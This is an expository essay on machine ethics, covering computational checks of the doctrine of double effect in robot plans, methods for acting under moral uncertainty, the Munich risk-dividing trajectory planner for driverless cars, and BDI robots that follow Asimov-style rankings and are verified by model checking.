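Judging each action in a robot's usual series of actions separately can be misleading, because a step that makes things worse may be necessary for a much better result. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the principles to whole plans and treats a plan's goals as the agent's intentions. A bad effect counts as a means if deleting it from some of the actions that produce it would stop the plan from achieving a goal.

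The program may have to try many combinations of deletions. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, deleting the light from only one leaves the room lit, so the program must also try deleting both. A bad effect that occurs 20 times in a plan gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

This affects how hard each principle is to apply:

- *Deontological* (no action in the plan is bad in itself): the program checks each action once, which is fast.
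- *Double effect:* the problem is co-NP-complete. One combination of deletions can prove that a plan is impermissible, but no known method can quickly rule out every combination in all cases.
- *Utilitarian:* the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe is harder still. The program must compare the plan's final state with every other state the robot could reach.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) finds that deciding whether a robot's values conflict in a given situation is also PSPACE-complete. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) surveys many such results and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That may be true, but these results concern the worst case. A five-step plan in which each step causes the same harm has only 32 combinations of deletions to check.

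A more practical problem is that the 2019 version judges whether the good outweighs the bad by requiring the total value of the final state to be positive. In its trolley model, diverting the trolley scores 5 for the survivors minus 1 for the man who dies. If the model also included six deaths elsewhere that nobody could prevent, the total would be −2, and saving the five would become impermissible. The original HERA avoids this by counting only effects that the action causes.

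*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) adds a program that finds why a plan fails a principle, for example because the plan includes lying and lying is bad.

### What a robot intends

The doctrine depends on intentions, and a robot's behaviour may not reveal them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. A checker therefore needs access to a system's intentions, so it can't check systems whose workings nobody can inspect. It also can't simply infer intentions from utilities, because winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few of them intend to do it.

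Critics of the doctrine can also use the example, since the choice of car makes no difference to the dog or the person. The car's liking for killing dogs matters mainly because of what it might do in other situations. That is a good reason to inspect the car, but it doesn't show that hitting the dog was wrong this time.

In HERA, a person lists the robot's intentions, and in the planning version these are the goals someone gave the robot. A BDI agent stores its intentions explicitly. A robot trained by reward has no such list, but a causal test might identify its intentions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts a definition on which, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good once that outcome was guaranteed. If Mr. Smith were going to believe the junkyard story anyway, the robot would have no need to lie, so by this test it intends his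 false belief, although HERA's model lists only his health as intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also separates intended outcomes from side effects, and makes intention depend on the agent's beliefs about what causes what.

None of these methods settles how finely to describe what the agent intends. In the 2019 planning paper, Lindner and colleagues model a man pushed off a footbridge to stop a trolley, with "dead on the track" as a single fact. Deleting this fact saves him but lets the trolley through, so his death counts as a means. If the modeller used two facts instead, "on the track" and "dead", deleting only "dead" would leave his body blocking the trolley, and his death would count as a side effect. The program would still forbid the push, but only because the modeller also labelled pushing as bad in itself.

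HERA's boat example has no such label. Suppose the heaviest passenger has a one-man raft and would survive if the boat sank. Throwing him overboard without the raft would then cause his death, but the loss of his weight, not his death, would save the other three. In HERA's terms his death is a side effect, so double effect still permits the crew to throw him in.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a hired killer who agrees to shoot the first mammal he sees in a zoo. That mammal turns out to be the zookeeper, and the killer argues that he intended only to kill a mammal. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes a warning that you could make any action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to do. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp's *Quinn on Double Effect* opens with a line from the Talmud: you can't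 cut off a chicken's head and then say you aren't responsible for its death.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves someone to further a purpose, even if the harm itself is of no use. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's F4 comes close to this because it deletes the whole person, so splitting "dead on the track" in two would make no difference. But F4 would also forbid chemotherapy. A designer has to choose between a narrow test that can be evaded by redescribing the case and a broad one that forbids ordinary treatment.

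Whoever writes the model may also let their moral judgment of an act influence how they describe it. Research by Joshua Knobe shows that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. For example, someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker may seem to intend the worker's death if the aim is to save a rare wildflower, but only to foresee it if the aim is to save five people.

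The refused-dose example can be redescribed in the same way. Notifying the nurse lets her visit the resident and persuade him to take his medicine. The modeller can accurately describe the bad effect in two ways. If the modeller lists it as "the nurse learns his secret", it is a means to protecting his health, and double effect forbids the call. If the modeller lists it as "he feels betrayed", it is a side effect, and double effect permits the call as long as the benefit is large enough.

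### When the theories disagree

The simplest way to combine theories is to permit an action only if every theory permits it. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel suggest that an action is likely to be acceptable to more people if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate or ask someone when the principles disagree. Requiring agreement works for their trolley and boat cases, but it leaves the care robot with no permissible option, because double effect forbids lying to Mr. Smith and utilitarianism forbids not lying.

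A designer could rank the theories instead. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a higher-ranked theory takes priority over a lower one. In one of its examples, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin, while an absolutist theory favours waiting. Ranking one theory above the other decides between these plans, but if the two rank equally, the robot needs another method.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) considers what a person should do if she has some confidence in each of several theories. She could follow the one she finds most likely, but the result then depends on how she divides up the theories. Suppose she has 60% confidence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The rival is now the one she finds most likely, although nothing relevant to her decision has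 changed.

Voting avoids this. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge who believes a murder suspect is innocent but knows an angry crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

| Theory | Confidence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
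| Deontology | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Following the most likely theory means convicting an innocent man. In pairwise votes weighted by confidence in each theory, a retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. But pairwise voting can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda rule always produces scores, because it gives an option points for each option ranked below it. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the rule seems to assign numbers to theories that supply only rankings.

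Votes also ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues prefer, where possible, to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If *C*(*t*) is the agent's confidence in theory *t*, and *V*ₜ(*a*) is how strongly that theory favours action *a*, the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

EC(*a*) = Σ *C*(*t*) × *V*ₜ(*a*)

They argue that moral uncertainty should work like any other kind. Someone unsure whether to eat chicken may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter morally, and it would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide.

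The formula needs every theory's numbers to be on the same scale, which is the main objection to it. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate the difficulty with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% confidence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% confidence in a deontological theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The totals are:

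- Left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right because of a theory in which it has almost no confidence. Dividing the deontological scores by 100 would not change how that theory ranks the options, but the totals would become −1.99 and −2.08, and the robot would go left. Szabo and colleagues propose using the median score, weighted by confidence, and prove that this prevents low-confidence theories from controlling the choice in this way. With only two theories, though, the weighted median is the score from the likelier one, so a theory with 51% confidence would always decide the choice, even if its preferred option were catastrophic under the theory with 49%.

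MacAskill and colleagues reply that comparisons between theories are often meaningful. When they aren't, one can put the theories' scores on a common scale by adjusting for variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. When a theory only ranks the options, as they think Kant's does, one can use a voting method to combine rankings.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tested voting and variance adjustment on simulated agents in small trolley worlds. Under voting, each theory had an equal budget of votes, weighted by the agent's confidence in that theory, and learned how to allocate it. In the basic trolley problem, the theory the agent had more confidence in won, regardless of how many people were on the track. When the agent could choose a compromise that was neither theory's favourite, it almost never did under voting. With variance adjustment,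 it chose the compromise when its confidence was split fairly evenly between the theories.

Variance adjustment had a different fault, because adding a "doomsday" button that both theories rated worst could change the agent's choice between the other two options. To see why, suppose the agent has 60% confidence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, and five people are on the track.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
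|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley, killing one | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |
| Press the doomsday button | −300 | −10 |

Without the button, each theory's preferred option leads by two standard deviations, so the agent follows utilitarianism, which has 60% of the weight, and diverts the trolley. Adding the button shrinks utilitarianism's lead for diverting to about 0.03 standard deviations and deontology's lead for doing nothing to about 0.22. The agent now does nothing, even though nobody would ever press the button.

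Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda rule and variance adjustment can each recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously. *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) argues that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every method of handling moral uncertainty gives pathological results. A designer may therefore have to choose which faults to accept.

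Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let the robot's confidence in a theory vary with the situation. If it has little time to predict the results of an action, it gives utilitarianism less weight when scoring that action. The robot can therefore choose an action that every theory scores lower than the alternative. In their example, two theories score the left room 1 and 4 and the right room 0 and 3, so both favour the left. But the theories' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, so the robot goes right because its total is 2.61, compared with 2.2 for the left.

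Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses in the combined figures. They compare it to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, although most of its largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. The comparison seems to count against them, because the departments' figures are the better guide to how Berkeley treated its applicants. Representing doubtful predictions as probabilities inside the utilitarian calculation would make more sense.

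In the refused-dose case, suppose the robot divides its confidence between minimising expected harm and the version of double effect that forbids calling the nurse. Calling the nurse has an expected harm of 0.2, and reminding the resident later has 0.8. Under double effect, suppose the call scores −*k* and the reminder 0. With 90% confidence in minimising harm, the robot calls the nurse if *k* is below 5.4, and with 50% it does so only if *k* is below 0.6. The designer would have to choose *k*, because double effect forbids the call without specifying how bad it is.

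## A vehicle that divides risk among road users

A driverless car has to compare many possible trajectories (paths with a speed at every point), so its designers need to combine their moral principles into one score. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) presents a planner that does this. Like Winfield's consequence engine, the planner predicts the results of each option, but it uses probabilities and scores every road user separately. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds a survey and further tests, and corrects one of the formulas.

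The planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. Generate candidate trajectories for the next two seconds and calculate each road user's risk on each of them.
2. Sort the candidates into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a cap on risk, and valid.
3. Calculate a cost for each candidate at the best level available.
4. Follow the cheapest one.

### Risk for each road user

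A road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is, which gives the probability *p*. The harm *H* runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision changes the person's speed. If A and B have masses *m* and speeds *v* and collide at angle α, the harm to A is:

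Δ*v*(A) = *m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2 *v*(A) *v*(B) cos α)

*H*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v*(A) − *c*(area)))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants *c* to American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The mass term assigns a smaller change in speed to whoever is in the heavier vehicle. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, she takes 94% of the change in speed and the car 6%.

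*H* is the probability that a collision causes at least a serious injury, so a death and a broken thigh bone count the same. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But weighting death and serious injury equally is still a moral choice, and a strange one, since most people would accept a much higher risk of a broken leg than of death.

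The risk to road user *i* on trajectory *u* is the highest value that *p* × *H* reaches during the two seconds:

*R*ᵢ(*u*) = max over *t* of *p*ᵢ(*u*, *t*) × *H*ᵢ(*u*, *t*)

### Four principles in one cost

With *n* road users, including the car itself, the planner calculates four quantities:

- *Total risk:* *J*(B) = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle, and it is utilitarian.
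- *Equality:* *J*(E) is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- *Worst off:* *J*(M) = (largest *H*ᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1. This is the maximin principle, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
- *Responsibility:* *J*(R) = Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far road user *i* is responsible for the danger.

It then combines them using weights *w*:

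*J*(Risk) = *w*(B)*J*(B) + *w*(E)*J*(E) + *w*(M)*J*(M) − (*w*(B)/*n*)*J*(R)

If there are valid trajectories, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and slow progress to *J*(Risk). If there are none, it minimises *J*(Risk) alone. The weights represent how much each principle matters, not how confident the designer is that it is true.

The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, such as a pedestrian who jumps in front of the car because he knows it will stop. The planner calculates the area each road user can reach lawfully, and assigns responsibility to anyone who would have to leave that area for a collision to happen. It can't distinguish a pedestrian who is showing off from one who is running for his life.

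The 2022 paper makes a serious mistake by leaving out the division by *n* in this term. With three road users and *r* = 0.5, the offender's risk is then weighted by 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so endangering him lowers the cost. The dissertation's version corrects this mistake.

The equality term has a similar problem. Suppose the planner raises the safest road user's risk by δ and helps nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. *J*(B) rises by δ/*n*, but *J*(E) falls by 2δ/*n*, so the total cost falls whenever *w*(E) is more than half of *w*(B). The equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their simulations meet this condition.

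### Two trajectories and three road users

Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey. People chose between pairs of options that gave two strangers different probabilities and amounts of harm, without knowing which stranger they might be. The 247 participants' average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst off and 0.12 for equality. These weights prevent levelling down unless the safest road user has a responsibility score above about 0.55. Most participants were men in Germany, many in their twenties, so the figures aren't a social consensus. Participants' weights also varied widely, especially for the worst off.

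A hypothetical emergency shows how much the weights matter. A car must either pass close to a cyclist or swing wide towards an oncoming car. Nobody is responsible for the danger, γ is 1, and comfort and progress don't matter. Each road user's entry is probability × harm.

| | Pass close | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Cyclist | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
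| Oncoming driver | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| *J*(B), average risk | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| *J*(E), inequality | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| *J*(M), greatest harm | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The total-risk term favours passing close, the maximin term favours swinging wide, and the equality term is the same for both. The planner passes close if 0.08 × *w*(B) is greater than 0.10 × *w*(M), which means the total-risk term must have more than 1.25 times the weight of the maximin term. With the survey's weights the ratio is about 1.5, so the car passes close, but with equal weights it would swing wide.

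The exponent γ can also change the result. Geisslinger describes it as an empirical factor that brings *J*(M) into a similar range to the other terms, but an engineer who adjusted it only for that purpose could reverse the car's decision without realizing it. If γ is 2, the greatest harms become 0.64 and 0.49, and total risk must have 1.875 times the weight of the worst off to outweigh it. The survey's weights then make the car swing wide.

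Swinging wide doesn't protect the worst off in any ordinary sense here. The cyclist's risk stays at 0.08, and the other two people's risks rise from 0.02 to 0.14. The maximin term ranks swinging wide higher because it leaves out the probability of a collision. If it used each person's risk instead, it would rank passing close higher, since the highest risk would be 0.08 when passing close and 0.14 when swinging wide.

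### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios: their ethical planner, a selfish one that minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were dangerous situations made by hand. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the test left out responsibility. Judged by the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people to less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

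Geisslinger then repeated the test with the survey's weights and with each principle alone. The table gives the total harm *H* from all the simulated collisions. The column for other vehicles is his total for all other road users minus his total for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
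| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish planner did. The table shows that people in other vehicles took on about twice as much of the shifted harm as those in the planner's own car (1.07 against 0.51), although Geisslinger describes it as a shift to the planner's own car. The people in other vehicles had not chosen to ride in a driverless car, so shifting harm to them needs more justification than shifting it to the car's own passengers would.

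The results give little support for combining the principles. Minimising total risk alone caused slightly less harm overall than combining them, and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well. Maximin alone was worse for pedestrians and cyclists than a selfish planner. But there were few collisions, so small differences between planners may be due to chance. In February 2023, TUM (2023), the Munich university where the planner was developed, announced plans to test it in a research vehicle. It had not yet driven on a road.

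Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner assesses risk only from its own car's point of view. A driver with the car in her blind spot can't predict what it will do, even if the car can predict her movements well. They calculated the risk from both sides and tested three planners in 683 scenarios. The first minimised the risk as seen from the car, the second the risk as seen by everyone else, and the third the average of the two. At a T-junction, the first planner turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited. Compared with the first planner, the third lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The second gave the worst overall results because it put the car in so much danger.

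Tolksdorf and colleagues argue persuasively for counting both viewpoints, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. They set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles didn't react.

### Weights and constraints

When principles are weighted costs, other considerations can outweigh any of them if enough is at stake, whereas a hard constraint, such as the strict duty of confidence in the refused-dose example, rules out an option whatever its benefits.

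*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), a report for Germany's transport ministry, contains 20 rules. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises the main ones. Protecting human life comes before protecting property. In an unavoidable accident, the car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It must always be clear whether the human or the computer is driving, and the car must store a record of this. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

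Reducing injuries is a matter of degree, so a cost function can express it, and *J*(B) roughly does. The car's other software must record who is driving.

Putting life before property is harder. If property damage has any fixed weight, a large enough repair bill outweighs a small risk of injury. The alternative is to compare injury risks first and use property only to break ties. But calculated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the car would wreck a parked van to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of injury. Geisslinger and colleagues leave property out of *H* altogether. A designer could instead treat very small differences in risk as ties, but someone would have to set the threshold.

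The ban on personal features applies to the planner's inputs, so Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of the harm model, which therefore underestimates the danger to a frail pedestrian. Leaving a feature out doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that small objects, including children, are harder for sensors to detect, and that unequal treatment may stay hidden unless developers check their results by features such as size or skin tone. Developers therefore need such features to test the planner, even though it should not use them to choose a trajectory.

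*J*(B) conflicts with the ban on offsetting victims because it lets a reduction in one person's risk offset an increase in another's. Trading tiny risks is easier to defend, because over many journeys the same people may gain on some and lose on others. But when a collision is nearly certain, trading risks amounts to trading victims, and the formula has no threshold separating the two.

A cap on each person's risk would help. In the invented emergency, a cap of 0.10 rules out swinging wide, whatever the weights are. The Munich planner's cap is softer, because it applies only if at least one trajectory satisfies it. This is sensible because a moving car has to follow some trajectory. In Geisslinger's example of a country road with heavy oncoming traffic, the planner overtook a slow scooter when there was no cap, but stayed behind the scooter with a cap of one in ten million.

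Across the 2,000 scenarios, a cap of 10⁻⁵ reduced the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a reduction about ten times as large as the difference between the ethical and selfish planners. The cap works largely because the planner stops trading safety against speed once every option exceeds it. Below the cap, the planner still accepts some danger to other people for a faster journey, and whoever sets the weights decides how much.

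The law also sets constraints, but a planner can't apply them directly. According to Hölzer, Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lets a car swerve instead of braking only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

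Each condition is hard to program, even though it seems clear. Swinging wide in the invented emergency has a 20% chance of ending in a collision, and the regulation as Hölzer describes it doesn't specify how likely a collision must be for the manoeuvre to count as causing one. Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair argue in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025) that European and German rules are too ambiguous for programmers to guide what cars do. If they are right, manufacturers currently set the thresholds.

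### Whether trolley cases help

Trolley cases treat every outcome as certain. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that driverless cars face a different kind of ethical problem, because they see only part of their surroundings and plan under uncertainty. Hölzer adds that trolley cases leave out two questions a car's designers must answer: how much probabilities matter, and how to compare injuries of different severity. The simulations support this objection. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually produced almost the same trajectory in any one scenario, yet across 2,000 scenarios the harm to pedestrians and cyclists differed by more than half. A few centimetres of extra space, repeated over millions of journeys, may matter more than what a car does in a trolley-style emergency.

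Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend trolley cases in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. They call such cases a "laboratory of the mind", in which removing realistic detail isolates a moral question. In their Microcar case, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to send a small driverless car into the empty car's path, killing the small car's passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair consider this impermissible, although they would allow a car to swerve away from five people and hit one.

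The planner's cost function can't make that distinction. If probability and harm are set to 1 for everyone who dies and 0 for everyone else, *J*(E) is 1/3 and *J*(M) is 1 whether five of the six people die or only one. Only *J*(B) changes, from 5/6 to 1/6, so with any positive weight on total risk, sacrificing the passenger has the lower cost. The scores are the same for the swerve. A designer who agrees with Paulo and Kirchmair would need to add a constraint, such as the doctrine of double effect. Trolley cases are useful for finding this kind of fault in a formula, even if no car ever faces one.

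In an earlier exchange, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. Conflict alone isn't a fault, since weights exist to settle it. The objection about context is stronger, because Rawls proposed maximin for the basic institutions of a society, and the planner applies it to two seconds of driving.

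Surveys based on trolley cases are a weaker guide to programming. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million answers to dilemmas that forced people to choose whom to save. When a much smaller study allowed people to treat both sides equally, the share who favoured those of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Hölzer checked that study's supplementary data and found that 81.6% of people appear to have chosen equal treatment even when one group was larger. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group, apparently reversing the figures.

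Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default in a crash scenario, because swerving involves new people and adds uncertainty. This seems a good rule for cars that can't reliably predict the results of a swerve. But the 2,000 scenarios aren't a fair test of it, because the simulated drivers never slow down for a car that has stopped in front of them.

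## A robot that reasons from beliefs and goals, checked by proof

The Munich planner turns each principle into a number, so finding out why the car swerved means working backwards from the sum of those numbers. A BDI agent instead keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions as separate statements and chooses by explicit rules. People can read these statements and rules, and a computer can check them. The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, with several groups of colleagues, have used such agents to prove that a machine chooses as its ethical rules require.

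### Intention as commitment

BDI agents are based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that are usually incomplete. An intention on this view involves a commitment, so it is more than the strongest desire of the moment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). Someone who has decided to go to a meeting stops asking whether to go and starts working out how to get there.

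Thinking takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that plans help by limiting what an agent has to think about. Suppose a woman decides to read a certain book today. She now has to work out how to get it, and can compare the library with the bookshop without comparing reading with everything else she might do. Her plan also rules out options that conflict with it. If she intends to pay cash for the book, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch.

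An agent's plans have to be fairly stable, or it would constantly reconsider them. But it should still change its mind if something important comes up, so Bratman and colleagues include an override that reopens a plan under conditions the designer chooses. Winfield's 2014 robot dithered because it had no commitment to its plans.

A typical BDI program repeats these steps:

1. Take in information from the sensors.
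2. Update its beliefs, and drop any goals it has achieved.
3. Find a rule whose conditions match its beliefs and goals.
4. Adopt the rule's instructions as an intention.
5. Carry out the next action.

For example, a care robot might have the goal of delivering a resident's medicine and the belief that he is in the garden. It selects a rule for reaching people outdoors, adopts the intention of going to the garden, and sets off.

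The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model formalises how an agent commits to goals and works out how to achieve them, but not how it chooses those goals. A burglar's plan can be consistent, detailed and stable, and a BDI program would carry it out as well as any other.

### From a veto to a plan of its own

The earliest ethical layers could only block actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces them to a governor that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor collected evidence about a proposed attack, compared that evidence with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoed the attack if it broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet.

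A veto can stop a robot from doing harm, but it can't make the robot rescue anyone. If the controller proposes two errands while a person is walking into danger, blocking both leaves the robot standing still. The 2014 robot avoided this by testing about 30 points on a grid, which is practical only in a small, simple space. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, instead gave the ethical layer a planner of its own. The layer has four parts:

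- A *simulator* predicts where the robot and the person will end up under each task that the controller proposes.
- A *planner* adds new tasks if the person would come too close to danger under all of those. It picks three points on her predicted path: the earliest one the robot can reach in time, and two further along.
- A *decision module*, which is a BDI agent written in Python, ranks the tasks and chooses one.
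- An *ethical black box* records the options, their scores, the agent's beliefs and the rules it used, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision.

Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's method suits this one kind of emergency and doesn't generalise well. The decision module also uses less of Bratman's theory than its name suggests. It has no goals, and it isn't committed to its previous choice because it chooses the best task again about once a second.

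### Asimov's laws as a ranking

The module follows Asimov's three laws of robotics, which Bremner and colleagues chose because they are simple and well known, not because they think robots should obey them. It compares any two tasks as follows:

1. Prefer the task that keeps the human further from danger.
2. If they tie and a human has given an order, prefer the task that comes closer to fulfilling it.
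3. If they still tie, prefer the task that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If they still tie, prefer the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, and otherwise the longer wait at the meeting point.

The fourth rule isn't Asimov's. The robot is less likely to fall over on a shorter walk, and its predictions are more likely to be wrong if it waits longer.

Two tasks tie on a law if both are good enough by its standard, which in most of the trials meant keeping the human, or the robot, at least 1.5 metres from danger. Below that distance, even small differences matter. If all the tasks leave the human too close to danger, the robot prefers one that leaves her 1.40 metres away to one that leaves her 1.39 metres away, even if it must destroy itself to gain the extra centimetre.

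In the Save Human trial, one Nao humanoid stands in for the human and walks towards a dangerous object, A. A second Nao, the ethical robot, has the task of going to a safe object, B. Its controller proposes A and B as destinations. Neither would stop the human, so the planner adds the interception points i1, i2 and i3, which lie in order along the human's path.

| Task | First Law | Third Law |
|---|---|---|
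| Go to A | Human too close to danger | Not needed |
| Go to B | Human too close to danger | Not needed |
| Go to i3 | Human too close to danger | Not needed |
| Go to i2 | Human safe | Robot too close to danger |
| Go to i1 | Human safe | Robot too close, but further away than at i2 |

Nobody has given an order, so the Second Law doesn't apply, and the robot heads for i1. The stand-in stops when the robot comes within half a metre. The robot then believes that she is safe and walks on to B. A layer that could only veto options would have had only A and B to choose from.

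### Five trials with Nao robots

The trials took place in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, where four cameras tracked both robots. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the stand-in.

| Human stand-in | Robot's task | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Go to A | Went to B to protect itself |
| Stands still | Go to A, on the human's order | Went to A |
| Walks to A | Go to B | Stopped the human, then went to B |
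| Walks to A | Go to A, on the human's order | Stopped the human, then went to A |
| Walks to A | Go to B, with the fourth rule switched on | Stopped the human nearer to A, then went to B |

In the last trial, the robot chose i2 because it would have longer to wait there. It met the stand-in on her path instead of approaching from the side, but much closer to the danger. Bremner and colleagues had reduced the safe distance to 1 metre to allow this.

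They describe one demonstration of each trial and call it representative of several. That is enough to show that the rules work as intended, but it gives no success rate to compare with the 2014 robot's 33 runs.

### Proving that the robot follows its ranking

Model checking is a kind of formal verification in which a program explores every state that a system can reach. Bremner and colleagues wrote software that translates the decision module's rules from Python into a form the model checker can run. The checker then supplies every combination of beliefs and comparison results, and tests whether the module's choice always respects the three laws:

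- If the chosen task puts the human in significant danger, the alternative puts her in more.
- If the alternative would fulfil the order better, it puts the human in more danger.
- If the alternative is safer for the robot, it is worse for the human or for the order.

Automatic translation was a response to an earlier difficulty. When Dennis and colleagues checked the original robot's rule in 2015, they rebuilt the program in other languages and ran it on a 5 × 5 grid. Their probabilities were very different from those in the experiments.

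With two tasks to choose from, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week because there were too many combinations. Each pair of tasks has three possible results under each of the three laws and two for the tie-break, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs and so have 54³ = 157,464 combinations, and five tasks form ten pairs and have about 2 × 10¹⁷.

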